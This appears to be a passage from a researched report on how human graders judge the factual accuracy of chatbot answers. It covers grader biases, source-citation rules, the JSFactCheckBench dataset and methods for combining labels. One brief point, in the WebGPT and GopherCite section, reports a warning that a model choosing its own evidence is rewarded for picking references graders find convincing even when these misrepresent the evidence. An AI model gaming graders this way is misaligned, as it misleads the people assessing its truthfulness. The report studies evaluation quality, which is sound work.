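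Graders can also read a claim too literally, for instance by rejecting "water boils at 100 °C" because it boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. PolitiFact's editors guard against this by asking whether a statement has another reading, according to *Cognitive Biases in Fact-Checking and Their Countermeasures* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2024). But a grader who always looks for a generous reading will pass some false claims.

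Finally, a bad impression of the whole answer can make its facts look wrong. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed Prolific workers pairs of chatbot answers. In some pairs, one answer was the same model's response to a different request. Workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers form an overall opinion first and let it influence each separate judgment. Giving graders single claims instead of whole answers should weaken this effect.

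### Why false claims look true

Confident wording can hide an error. In the sentence "The Suez Canal unquestionably opened in 1859," the word "unquestionably" suggests that somebody has already checked the date. Work on the canal began in 1859, but it opened in 1869.

Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of tone by giving five language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Prolific workers, who had instructions to use Wikipedia or Google, marked which answers contained factual errors. The researchers then carefully graded a sample themselves. Leaving out answers in which the model refused to respond, the results were:

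| Tone of the answers | Share in which workers reported a factual error | Share in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Authoritative answers looked the most accurate by the workers' labels and the least accurate by the researchers'. The researchers' sample was small. Their percentages correspond to errors in 14 of 57 authoritative answers and 6 of 48 cautious ones, so the difference between those two rates could be due to chance. But the workers reported errors in only 2.2% of the authoritative answers, while the researchers found them in about a quarter, and chance can't explain that gap. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could see each answer's tone, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased.

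Besides changing the tone, the hidden instructions tended to make cautious answers shorter, so those answers contained fewer statements that could be wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) isolated tone better by changing only words that express certainty, such as "might" and "obvious". Each of 800 Mechanical Turk workers read one AI explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short scenario, and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The researchers had planted an error in most of the explanations.

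Confident wording lowered the odds that a worker would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. If 66% of workers would report an error in neutral wording, about 54% would report it in confident wording. Workers' stated trust in the system did not change, so an organiser couldn't detect the effect by asking graders how much they trust a model. But the 39% figure is a single estimate for flawed and sound explanations together, so confident wording may also have reduced false alarms. In that case, workers would have become less suspicious but no worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

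Moral reasoning is also harder to check than a date, so the size of the effect may not carry over to factual claims. But its direction fits other research. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators got worse at recognising chatbot errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), answers labelled "high confidence" got an average accuracy rating of 3.77, compared with 3.62 for those labelled "low confidence". The averages for correct and incorrect answers were almost identical to those two figures, so the label affected ratings about as much as the truth did.

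An organiser can reduce the influence of confident wording by deleting words such as "unquestionably" when splitting answers into claims. This doesn't work when the grader must also check the certainty, as in "all historians agree".

A real source can also mislead a grader if it doesn't support the chatbot's claim. Suppose a chatbot cites a trial as proof that a drug prevents heart attacks, but the trial measured only cholesterol. A grader who checks only that the trial exists and covers the right drug will pass the claim. Still, sources usually help. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people rely less on incorrect answers. Sources help most when the grader reads the passage that should support the claim.

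One wrong detail can also escape notice in a long sentence that is otherwise true. For example, "Marie Curie, a physicist from Warsaw, shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and won it again in 1911" is wrong only because her second prize was in chemistry. If a sentence has five details and a grader checks three at random, the grader will miss a single error 40% of the time. Each correct detail may make the grader less inclined to check the next. Splitting the sentence into separate claims prevents this.

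Missing information is even harder to spot. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, workers reported an error in 69% of explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported an error in 15.5% of explanations with no planted error, so some of the 39% were probably lucky guesses. Graders may therefore miss claims that mislead by omission, such as "the town's crime rate halved" when the police had changed how they counted crimes.

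Fatigue can cause either kind of error. After two hours of grading, a grader who knows that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 might pass a claim that it took place in 1067. If most of a model's claims are true, tired graders may get into the habit of choosing "true", and fatigue would then mainly cause them to miss false claims.

### When a wrong verdict comes from an AI system

Reviewers may also leave a mistake uncorrected because of who made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and an incorrect score of 5 out of 10. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the score came from either a colleague or an AI grader.

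For some teachers, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair score was 8 and the given score of 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair score was 2 and the given score was too lenient. Teachers then gave their own score, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off.

| Given score | Average distance, colleague's score | Average distance, AI score | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
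|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the score was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger if teachers believed an AI system had given the score. After adjusting for characteristics such as the teacher's age, subject and county, the difference was 0.30, which is 22% of 1.38. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or 14%.

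For lenient scores, the difference was not statistically significant. But the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, so this result alone doesn't show that the AI label made no difference. In a combined analysis, Goulas and colleagues found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient scores, which is better evidence. Teachers also ended up further from the fair score in the lenient case than in the harsh one, whichever label they saw.

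The reason for the difference is less clear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh AI grader because they saw it as competent. But the paper also reports that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both cases, and the researchers asked about ability only after teachers had given their scores.

A harsh score gives too little credit for correct answers, much as a checker does when it rejects a true claim. The experiment therefore suggests that a human reviewer may be more likely to let such a mistake stand when an automatic checker made it than when a colleague did. It doesn't show how well people find factual errors, because teachers had the correct answers in front of them. It also doesn't test whether people judge a claim differently when they know an AI system wrote it. And teachers could correct a score partway, whereas a reviewer choosing between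 "true" and "false" must accept the verdict or overturn it.

Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity and time pressure could make reviewers either more deferential or more independent in real work. Having reviewers regrade without seeing the first verdict avoids the problem. If they must see it, an organiser can at least hide its source.

### Which biases have evidence behind them

Lists of cognitive biases, the systematic errors to which human thinking is prone, offer many further explanations. Soprano and colleagues gathered 221 biases from the literature and selected 39 that might affect fact-checkers. They deliberately kept biases that seemed unlikely to matter, so that the list would miss as few as possible. It is therefore a good source of ideas to test, but a bias's place on it isn't evidence that the bias changes verdicts. The evidence varies:

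| Bias | What a grader might do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Follow an AI system's wrong verdict | Experiments with crowd workers, and with teachers for harsh scores |
| Anchoring | Stay too close to the first score or source seen | Suggestive: teachers corrected only part of the wrong score, but no group worked without one |
| Overconfidence | Skip a check because the answer seems obvious | Suggestive: specialists in *DeepFact* were confident but often wrong |
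| Confirmation bias | Look for evidence that fits an existing belief | Suggestive: crowd workers' political leanings affected their labels in earlier studies that Soprano and colleagues review |
| Illusory truth | Believe a claim because it is familiar or easy to read | Well established in psychology, but less direct for graders of AI claims |
| Conservatism | Change an outdated belief too little after seeing new evidence | Only plausible for graders |
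| Salience | Let one striking detail decide the verdict on the whole claim | Only plausible for graders |

Most of these biases can produce either kind of error. A grader with confirmation bias will mark some true claims false because they contradict a cherished belief, and some false claims true because they support it. If a group of graders shares a belief, their labels could therefore be wrong in both directions, depending on the topic.

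Soprano and colleagues also list 11 countermeasures, but they warn that removing one bias can introduce another. For example, they recommend a search engine the organiser controls, partly so that graders don't copy a verdict from a news site. But if the engine leaves out too many pages, graders will more often find nothing and may reject more true claims.

### Separating errors by claim, grader and occasion

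An organiser who doesn't know which of these causes is at work can still find out where the errors arise. In the basic model by Chew and colleagues, grader i's tendency to label claim j correctly on occasion t is:

Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

The terms are the claim's true label (μⱼ), its difficulty (βⱼ), the grader's stable tendencies (ρᵢ) and passing circumstances (σᵢⱼₜ). A curve converts their total into the probability that the grader's label is correct.

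Chew and colleagues tried the model on the 500 sentence pairs that four graders had labelled for *VariErr NLI*. They first counted a label as wrong if it differed from the consensus. On the model's scale, the standard deviation was 0.74 between items and 0.30 between graders, so items differed more in difficulty than graders did in accuracy. Ambiguity multiplied the odds of an error by about nine. The published estimates imply that a typical grader errs on about 6% of clear items and 35% of ambiguous ones. This difference partly follows from the definitions, because the researchers called an item ambiguous if graders had accepted more than one label for it.

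The result reversed when they counted a label as wrong only if the grader later rejected their own explanation for it. The standard deviation was then 1.19 between graders and only 0.05 between items. How much of the error seems to come from the items therefore depends on what counts as an error. Four graders are also too few to show how much people differ in general. The study couldn't properly measure how much one grader's labels vary either, because its two "trials" were different ways of scoring the same label rather than labels given on separate days.

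For factual claims, an organiser could get a clearer answer by having several graders label the same known-answer items twice, a few weeks apart. The pattern of mistakes then points to a remedy. Most of the remedies below come from Chew and colleagues:

| Source of the error | Pattern in the labels | Likely causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | Most graders make the same mistake both times | Ambiguous wording, confident tone, missing or misleading sources | Try out claims in advance, clarify the guidelines, ask for reasons, provide better sources |
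| The grader | One grader repeats a mistake that others avoid | Outdated knowledge, lack of expertise, over-literal reading | Select for expertise, practise on shared examples, adjust for known tendencies |
| The occasion | A grader gets the item right once and wrong once | Fatigue, distraction, haste | Shorten sessions, vary the order of claims, monitor response times, discard rushed labels |

The organiser should keep true and false items separate here too, because a strict grader and a lenient one can be equally accurate overall but need opposite advice.

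The pattern of graders' mistakes also determines whether hiring more graders would help. Suppose each grader is wrong 20% of the time, and three graders vote on every claim. If their mistakes are independent, as lapses of attention might be, the majority will be wrong only about 10% of the time, but if the same 20% of claims mislead everyone, it will still be wrong 20% of the time. Voting can increase the error rate when most graders share a mistaken belief. If 60% of graders hold the same outdated belief, a majority of three randomly chosen graders will be wrong about it 65% of the time.

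## Requiring graders to cite their sources

If graders must cite a source for each label, other people can check their work. The rule won't stop a grader from trusting a bad page, but the citation identifies the page, so after correcting one label, reviewers can find every other label that relied on it. The rule also makes grading slower and can leave many true claims without a verdict. Niwa and colleagues applied a version of it to JSFactCheckBench, the Japanese test set described earlier, and published enough detail to show its drawbacks and what it misses.

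### What to record

In working form, the rule asks a grader to fill in four fields besides the label:

| Field | What the grader records | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Page | The address, with a saved copy | Trusting an unreliable page |
| Passage | The exact words that settle the claim | Misreading, or citing a real source that doesn't support the claim |
| Date | The date as of which the label holds, and the date of the page | Outdated knowledge or evidence |
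| Search | If nothing turned up, the queries tried and the pages read | Giving up after a thin search |

One claim in JSFactCheckBench is that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money. Its record has the label "Refuted", a code for the page, the date 15 February 2026 and a passage stating that ambulance users currently pay nothing. A reviewer can check this in seconds. If Japan later introduces a charge, the date will show that the label was right when the grader chose it.

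The passage a grader cites has to make sense by itself. Niwa and colleagues told graders to copy a table entry together with its heading, and to use only text on the cited page, not on pages it links to. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, graders could select up to three sentences per claim. They could also tick a box if the source was of poor quality or if they were too uncertain to judge, for instance because it was too technical. Without such a box, a grader who doesn't understand a page may record that it doesn't support the claim. Storing the cited passages helps later auditors find labels that don't match their evidence, as happened with SciFact, a set of scientific claims.

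The field for recording searches is easy to forget because a grader who found nothing has no source to paste. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that crowd workers who checked politicians' statements tried to find reliable sources but tended to pick one from the first page of search results. If a grader looks no further than that page and chooses "not enough information", only a record of the search will show that the label is poorly supported.

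### How JSFactCheckBench was built

The 1,913 claims come from 170 chatbot answers to 85 questions about misleading information that had spread on Japanese social media. Before searching for evidence, the team drew up a list of 1,397 approved web domains. To avoid judging reliability themselves, they relied on outside institutions:

- the registry that issues restricted addresses to governments, universities, companies and other organisations
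- Japan's newspaper publishers' association
- the Tokyo Stock Exchange
- Wikipedia's editors, whose repeated citations admitted another 322 domains

Fixing the list in advance stops graders from choosing a source to suit their verdict.

For each claim, the three professional graders read the same pages, up to ten from a single automatic search. If the search didn't return the page that would have settled a claim, none of the graders saw it. Each label took about three minutes, and the work cost about $7.50 per claim and $14,632 in total.

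### Judging a claim as of a date

The answers to 46% of the questions can change over time, many of them within a year. One example is whether the Apple Vision Pro headset has a Formula 1 app. Niwa and colleagues therefore judged each claim as of the day they collected its evidence, unless the claim named another time.

If a label has no date, it can go from correct to wrong without anyone noticing. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined time-sensitive questions in five popular test sets and found that 24–64% of the recorded answers were out of date by July 2025. One set still gave China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answered "India" was marked wrong. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong in this way on 17–24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the set. These figures are approximate because an automatic search supplied the current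 answers. When people checked a sample, about 10% of those answers didn't match the evidence the search had found.

An outdated passage can lead a model to give outdated answers. BoolQ, one of the five sets, comes with a passage for each question. Without the passages, the model Qwen2.5-7B matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than it matched the recorded answers, but with them it matched the recorded answers 12.2 points more often. An outdated passage could mislead a human grader too, so the record should include the page's own date.

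### What the 94% check covers

Two new graders relabelled 50 claims to check the original labels. Both agreed with the original label on 47 claims (94%, with a 95% interval of roughly 84% to 98%). But they saw the passage that the original grader had used, so the check tested how people had read the evidence, not how well they had searched for it.

The check would have missed the error about the Golden Gate Bridge, because the new graders would have read the same travel page. It also reveals little about claims labelled "not enough information", because their records contain no deciding passage to show a new grader.

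Finding the evidence may be harder than judging a claim against it. Niwa and colleagues gave six language models the same claims. When given the deciding passage, the models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 on macro F1. When they had to find the evidence among candidate pages, they scored between 0.46 and 0.71. People may not show the same pattern, but a check that gives them the passage can't rule out that they do.

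A better check would be to give new graders only the claim and the date, let them search from scratch, and compare both their labels and their sources with the originals. At the project's rate of $2.50 per label, having two people regrade 50 claims would cost $250. Searching from scratch would take longer, but even at four times that price the check would cost far less than the original grading.

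### When the evidence doesn't settle a claim

Graders labelled 929 claims "Supported", 250 "Refuted" and 559, or 29%, "NotEnoughInfo". They judged the other 175 impossible to verify even in principle. The chatbots' error rate depends heavily on how a score treats the 559:

| Treatment of "NotEnoughInfo" | Share of claims counted as false |
|---|---|
| Count them as true | 14% |
| Leave them out | 21% |
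| Count them as false | 47% |

Counting "NotEnoughInfo" claims as false more than doubles the error rate compared with leaving them out. This is unfair to claims like one in the grading guidelines, that Ohtani was born at 21:03 on 5 July 1994, because a page can confirm the date without mentioning the minute. But leaving such claims out assumes that they are false as often as the rest. They aren't all trivial details, since graders also chose "NotEnoughInfo" for 29% of the claims that directly answered a question.

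Only two claims in the set had no approved page, so graders who couldn't settle a claim usually had evidence to read. An organiser could give a random 50 of the 559 unsettled claims to specialists who have more time and can use any source. If they settled all 50 and found 10 false, the organiser would estimate that 112 of the 559 were false and that the overall error rate was about 21%.

Some automatic scores treat unsupported claims as false. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) examined one of these, VeriScore, in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* VeriScore checks each claim against ten web search results and gives a true claim without support the same label as a false one. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

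JSFactCheckBench has the opposite problem with claims that something did not happen, such as the claim that Japan's weather agency has not announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024. If none of the candidate pages mentions the event, graders mark the claim "Supported" and add a comment that they found nothing. This rule is sensible for a weather warning, which the press would report. But ten pages that don't mention an obscure event prove little, so graders could mark false claims as supported. The comments at least make these labels easy to find and recheck.

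The rule for merging labels also lets one careless reading determine the verdict, because one grader with a passage overrules two who chose "NotEnoughInfo". If each of the three graders independently accepted an irrelevant passage for 5% of the claims that the evidence can't settle, about 14% of those claims would get at least one unjustified verdict. An organiser should have someone reread the passage whenever a verdict depends on a single grader.

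### WebGPT, GopherCite and attribution

Grading against quoted evidence became prominent in 2021 as a way to make graders' work easier. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, quote passages and write answers based on them. They thought that having graders research each claim would be too difficult and subjective, so they asked graders to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported it, and to rate how trustworthy the references were. Graders then chose the better of two answers. They agreed with one another on 73% of these choices, but that figure measures agreement on overall preference, not on whether claims were supported.

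WebGPT also used a loose date rule in one comparison with answers from Reddit. Graders counted an answer as accurate if it had been accurate at any time in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all valid answers to a question about the current US president. This rule may be fair for comparing answers written in different years, but it is unsuitable for gold labels.

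In the same year, Rashkin and colleagues formally defined the idea as the "attributable to identified sources" standard. Their "According to P, s" test applies at a stated time, because the meaning of a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on when it is said.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepMind's GopherCite, which could quote sources only word for word. Graders marked an answer "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They had to mark an answer unsupported if they knew it was false, so the label mixed support with truth. On a set of factual questions, graders found 80% of the best version's answers both plausible and supported. But the model was no more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.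 Menick and colleagues explain that even a document about a fictional world can support an answer.

Both models chose the evidence that graders saw. Nakano and colleagues warned that this rewards a model for picking references that graders will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. In one example from the paper, WebGPT relied on an unreliable source and answered that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". JSFactCheckBench reduces this risk by searching for evidence separately from the model that wrote the answer.

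### When approved sources are wrong or one-sided

An approved list can't guarantee that a supported claim is true. Niwa and colleagues approved whole domains and acknowledge that pages within a domain can differ in quality. A ministry's website may still host guidance that the ministry has replaced. Graders can catch some of these errors by looking for an approved page that contradicts the claim before they mark it "Supported". Separate labels for support and truth also help.

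The choice of sources can also change a score substantially. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote full-length answers. The models' ranking also changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Scores based on different sources are therefore not comparable, even if the graders and the claims are the same.

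Critics can also object that such lists favour official views. In JSFactCheckBench, about 39% of the pages graders cited came from national or local government sites. More than a quarter of the questions are about medicine and another 14% are about nuclear energy, subjects on which a government may be defending its own policy. The list also includes company websites, so graders could settle a claim about a product by relying on the company's own description of it.

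This objection is serious for disputed subjects but weak for practical ones. A government site is probably the best place to find out whether ambulances are free. For disputed claims, an organiser could require a second source of a different kind, or record only that the ministry says the claim is true. Publishing the list and the cited pages also lets critics count how many verdicts depend on official sources and regrade those claims using other sources.

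### Whether the requirement makes graders more accurate

There appears to be no published experiment that compares graders of AI claims with and without a source requirement. The nearest one used news articles. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, had Mechanical Turk workers rate how misleading 368 articles were. One group only read the article. Another also had to search for evidence and paste in the search terms and the best link. A third reviewed links that the second group had found. The researchers compared the ratings with those of four journalists:

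| What workers did | Correlation of one worker with one journalist | Workers needed to match one journalist | Workers needed to match three journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 0.46 | 7.7 | More than 54 |
| Searched and gave a link | 0.52 | 3.4 | 15.2 |
| Reviewed others' links | 0.52 | 3.8 | More than 54 |

Graders who had to search did better, but the requirement may not be the only reason. The task was harder to learn, and only 28% of the people assigned to it qualified, compared with 41% of those who only had to read. The searchers may therefore have already been more careful or more skilled. The experiment also can't separate the effect of searching from that of having to give a link. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) mentions earlier research in which crowd workers gave better answers when asked to justify them, but they were judging whether documents were relevant to a search.

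Workers in the third group, who were all given the same pages, agreed with one another more than the searchers did, but large panels of them matched the journalists less well. Resnick and colleagues suggest that sharing links led the workers to make the same mistakes. Any project that gives all its graders the same pages could have this problem, including JSFactCheckBench, which used three graders.

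Searchers earned $1 per article and readers 50 cents. By the table's figures, matching one journalist would take four searchers or eight readers, which costs $4 either way. (The paper's discussion gives eleven readers and $5.50, which doesn't fit its own results.) Matching two or more journalists was possible only with evidence from outside the article, as even 54 readers were not enough. The requirement is therefore worthwhile mainly when an organiser needs very good labels.

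A project can limit the cost by requiring full records for only some claims. For most of the WebGPT project, graders had to complete every step on a random 10% of comparisons and only had to give a final rating on the rest. Full records also suit the small, carefully graded sample used to correct a large set of cheap labels. At the price Niwa and colleagues paid, a sample of 500 claims would cost about $3,750.

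It is still unclear whether the requirement pushes graders toward "unsupported". In the GopherCite study, graders accepted only 83.5% of the answers people had written for the question set, even with the original evidence attached. Some of those answers may have been faulty, but graders applying a strict standard of support probably also rejected some good ones. In the news experiment, workers who searched or reviewed links agreed more often on both extremes of the scale, "not misleading at all" and "false or extremely misleading", so they don't seem to have simply become more suspicious. An organiser could test this by randomly assigning graders to work with or without the requirement and comparing how many hidden true claims each group rejects.

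## Settling disagreements between graders

When graders give a claim different labels, the organiser must settle on one gold label. The main options, from cheapest to most expensive, are a majority vote, a rule that ranks the labels, statistical weighting of the graders, discussion, a separate adjudicator and a panel. The first three only combine existing labels, so they tend to keep any mistake that most graders share. The other three can correct such mistakes by bringing in new evidence or arguments, but organisers usually use them only for disputed claims and don't recheck those on which everyone agreed.

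### Majority voting

Suppose five graders are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ = 0.264 + 0.396 + 0.237 = 0.896

Voting should therefore raise accuracy from 75% to about 90%. In the study by Jain and colleagues, individual crowd workers were right 75.1% of the time, but the majority vote, with about 5.5 labels per sentence, was right on only 80.6% of sentences.

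The calculation assumes that all claims are equally hard and that graders make mistakes independently. In practice, graders can find no evidence about some claims and have to guess. Each grader is then right half the time, and so is the majority. Other claims lead most graders into the same mistake, and the majority's label is then less likely to be right than a single grader's.

A mix of easy and hard claims can reproduce the result. Suppose graders are right 88% of the time on 70% of the claims, but only 45% of the time on the other 30%. Their average accuracy is still 75.1%. A majority of five is right on 98.6% of the easier claims and 40.7% of the harder ones, or 81.2% overall. With more graders, accuracy peaks at 81.4% with seven and falls to about 75% with 101, because the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right on the easier claims and increasingly likely to be wrong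 on the harder ones.

Other crowd-labelled datasets show similar shortfalls. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset in which ten workers judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average worker was right 83.6% of the time and the majority vote 89.3%. If the workers' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 99% of the time. On a set of music clips, the majority vote (69.7%) was less accurate than the average worker (73.3%). This can happen when the workers who label the most clips are also the least accurate, because they have more influence on the vote than on the average, which counts each worker once.

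Voting also needs a rule for ties. Jain and colleagues counted tied sentences as inaccurate. With six independent graders who are each right 75% of the time, 13% of claims end in a tie. If ties counted as false, the vote would mark 17% of true claims as false but only 4% of false claims as true. An odd number of graders prevents ties when there are only two labels.

### Rules that rank the labels

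A ranking rule lets some labels override others regardless of the vote. Niwa and colleagues used a rule in which a verdict backed by evidence beats "NotEnoughInfo". It settled 98% of the labels automatically and left about 40 claims for discussion. This rule works well when one grader has found a passage the others missed, but it also lets one careless reading decide the label.

The same rule kept "Unevaluable" only if all three graders chose it. If two graders thought a sentence was an opinion and the third marked it "Supported", the gold label became "Supported". An organiser who uses such a rule should keep the individual labels so that anyone can later find the claims where graders disagreed about whether there was anything to check.

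A more cautious ranking favours leaving claims unsettled. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes an automatic checker whose verdict becomes "not enough information" unless it can point to a passage that justifies a firmer one. If it finds passages on both sides, it must answer "conflicting evidence". *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives its AI judge a similar instruction, but only for conflicts that the passages don't explain through, for example, a correction, a later date or a different person of the same name. The judge also must not let repeated or copied passages outweigh the other side.

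Human graders could follow the same rules. A conflict rule would have sent the disputed claim about the Golden Gate Bridge's record to someone else for a closer look instead of to a vote. The drawback is that more claims need a closer look or stay unsettled.

### Weighting graders by their accuracy

If the organiser knows how accurate each grader is, they can give more weight to the votes of better graders. If graders err independently, and a grader has the same probability p of being right on true and false claims, the best weight for that grader's vote is log(p/(1 − p)). A grader who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so one 95% grader outweighs three 70% graders.

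Known-answer items can supply these accuracy figures. Without them, the organiser can use a method that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, which *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) describes as an approximation to the best weighting. It estimates the graders' error rates and the correct labels together:

1. Guess each claim's label, usually by majority vote.
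2. Treat the guesses as correct, and work out how often each grader marks true claims true and false claims false. Also work out what share of the claims is true.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each claim is true.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the probabilities in place of the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

Here is one round with three graders and five claims:

| Claim | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C | Majority | Probability of being true after one round |
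|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | True | 69% |
| 2 | True | False | True | True | 69% |
| 3 | False | False | True | False | 0% |
| 4 | False | True | False | False | 0% |
| 5 | True | False | False | False | 53% |

The majority marked claims 1 and 2 true and the other three false. If the majority is right, A marked both true claims true, while B and C each marked one of them true, and each grader marked two of the three false claims false.

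Step 3 multiplies the probabilities of the labels that claim 5 received. If the claim is true, the product is 2/5 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.100. If it is false, the product is 3/5 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.089. The probability that it is true is therefore 0.100/0.189, or 53%, which overturns the majority's label. A's label outweighs the other two because A agreed with the majority on the other four claims, while B and C each disagreed with it on two. A second round raises the probability to 68%.

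Five claims are far too few for real use. The zeros in the table rest on the assumption that A never marks a true claim false, and A's labels on two claims can't establish that. Software usually adds a small amount to each count to prevent such false certainty.

The method fails when most graders share a mistake. Suppose graders A, B and C all correctly mark one true claim and two false ones. A also correctly marks two other claims true, but B and C mark them false because they both use the same outdated reference book. Judged against the majority vote, B and C look perfect, while A appears to have marked two of four false claims true. The method then gives the two disputed claims no chance of being true, and further rounds don't change the result.

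Known-answer items can partly protect against false beliefs that graders share. *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of labelled video clips, fixed the labels of trusted items in advance and used each person's errors on them as the starting estimate of that person's error rates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels in the same way to combine the answers of just two graders, both language models. But the starting error rates won't reflect a shared false belief if the known-answer items don't cover its subject.

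The Dawid–Skene method can do much better than majority voting in favourable conditions. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated graders, with three, five or seven labels per item, and found that the method recovered six to seven percentage points more of the correct labels. When no graders deliberately gave wrong answers, the gain was only 3.0 to 3.5 points. When graders tended to make one kind of error more than the other, it rose to 8.7 to 10.8 points. The simulated graders made their errors independently, so the gain would probably be smaller with real graders.

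### When each claim has only a few graders

The Dawid–Skene method ignores the difficulty of individual claims. Item-response models, which come from educational testing, estimate it as well. In the simplest version, the probability that grader j labels claim i correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

Here θⱼ is the grader's ability and βᵢ is the claim's difficulty. A grader with an ability of 1 is right 73% of the time on a claim of difficulty 0, but 27% of the time on a claim of difficulty 2.

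Examiners normally know the right answers when they fit such a model. Wullschleger and colleagues adapted it for cases where nobody knows them. Their version starts from the majority vote, then alternates between estimating the labels and estimating ability and difficulty. It also assumes that graders' abilities cluster around a common average, so a grader who has given only a few labels gets an estimate close to that average instead of an extreme one.

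On a set of animal photographs, the models beat majority voting with one to four labels per photograph. They produced the best labels on four of six datasets, though only by small margins over the next-best method. The animal photographs were a favourable test because only 20 people labelled them, at roughly 2,600 photographs each, which gave the models plenty of information about each person. A project in which hundreds of workers grade 25 claims each would provide much less.

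Modelling difficulty still leaves the results vulnerable to mistakes that graders share. Wullschleger and colleagues note that the solution could swap true and false if more than half the labels were wrong. The models also recovered difficulty less reliably than ability.

### Whether discussion improves accuracy

Discussion takes more time because graders have to work through the same claim together. It reliably increases agreement, but fewer studies test whether it improves accuracy. In *FactPICO* (2024), evaluators of medical summaries talked through their disagreements, and their agreement rose even on 15 documents that they labelled independently afterwards. They had probably come to understand the questions in the same way, which is useful but doesn't show that their labels were right.

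Agreement means even less if graders have seen the expected answer. Trainees labelling conversations for *DeliChess* (2026) matched the reference labels 65.4% of the time at first, and 92.3% after they had seen those labels and revised their own. *DeliChess* warns against treating the second figure as independent agreement.

The best evidence that discussion improves accuracy comes from *Cicero* (2018). Crowd workers judged what relation a sentence states between two people or things, a question with a known answer. Back-and-forth argument raised individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points when workers exchanged arguments only once.

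Such discussions work partly because one person with a good argument can correct everyone else. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion over crowdsourcing* describes research on this "truth wins" effect, which occurs when group members can demonstrate that an answer is right. A grader who finds an engineering source for the bridge's record can show it to the others. It is harder to demonstrate whether "most states" consider the UN Security Council illegitimate, so graders discussing that claim may adopt the most confident person's view.

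Discussion may also help more with false claims than with true ones. In *Thinking together* (Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante, 2026), 111 students rated two false and two true news items on a six-point scale. They then discussed some items in groups of three for six minutes, wrote about the others alone, and rated all the items again. For false items, average accuracy rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after discussion. The rise from 3.88 to 4.08 after writing alone was not significant. Accuracy on true items fell from 3.30 to 3.15, but this change was not significant either.

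These results could mean that discussion helped students spot falsehoods, but they could also be partly due to students becoming more suspicious in general. Carbone and colleagues suggest that even a weak argument can raise doubts about a story, while only solid evidence can confirm one. The students didn't simply follow one another, though. Of the 44 students whose partners had started out less accurate about the false item, 16 got worse after the discussion, but 11 improved.

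The study used only two items of each kind, though, which is too few to show much about false alarms. Students could also reasonably have doubted one of the "true" items, a newspaper article claiming that reusing surgical masks does more harm than wearing none. An organiser could run a better test by having graders label claims with known answers, many of them true, before and after discussing them.

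### Adjudicators and panels

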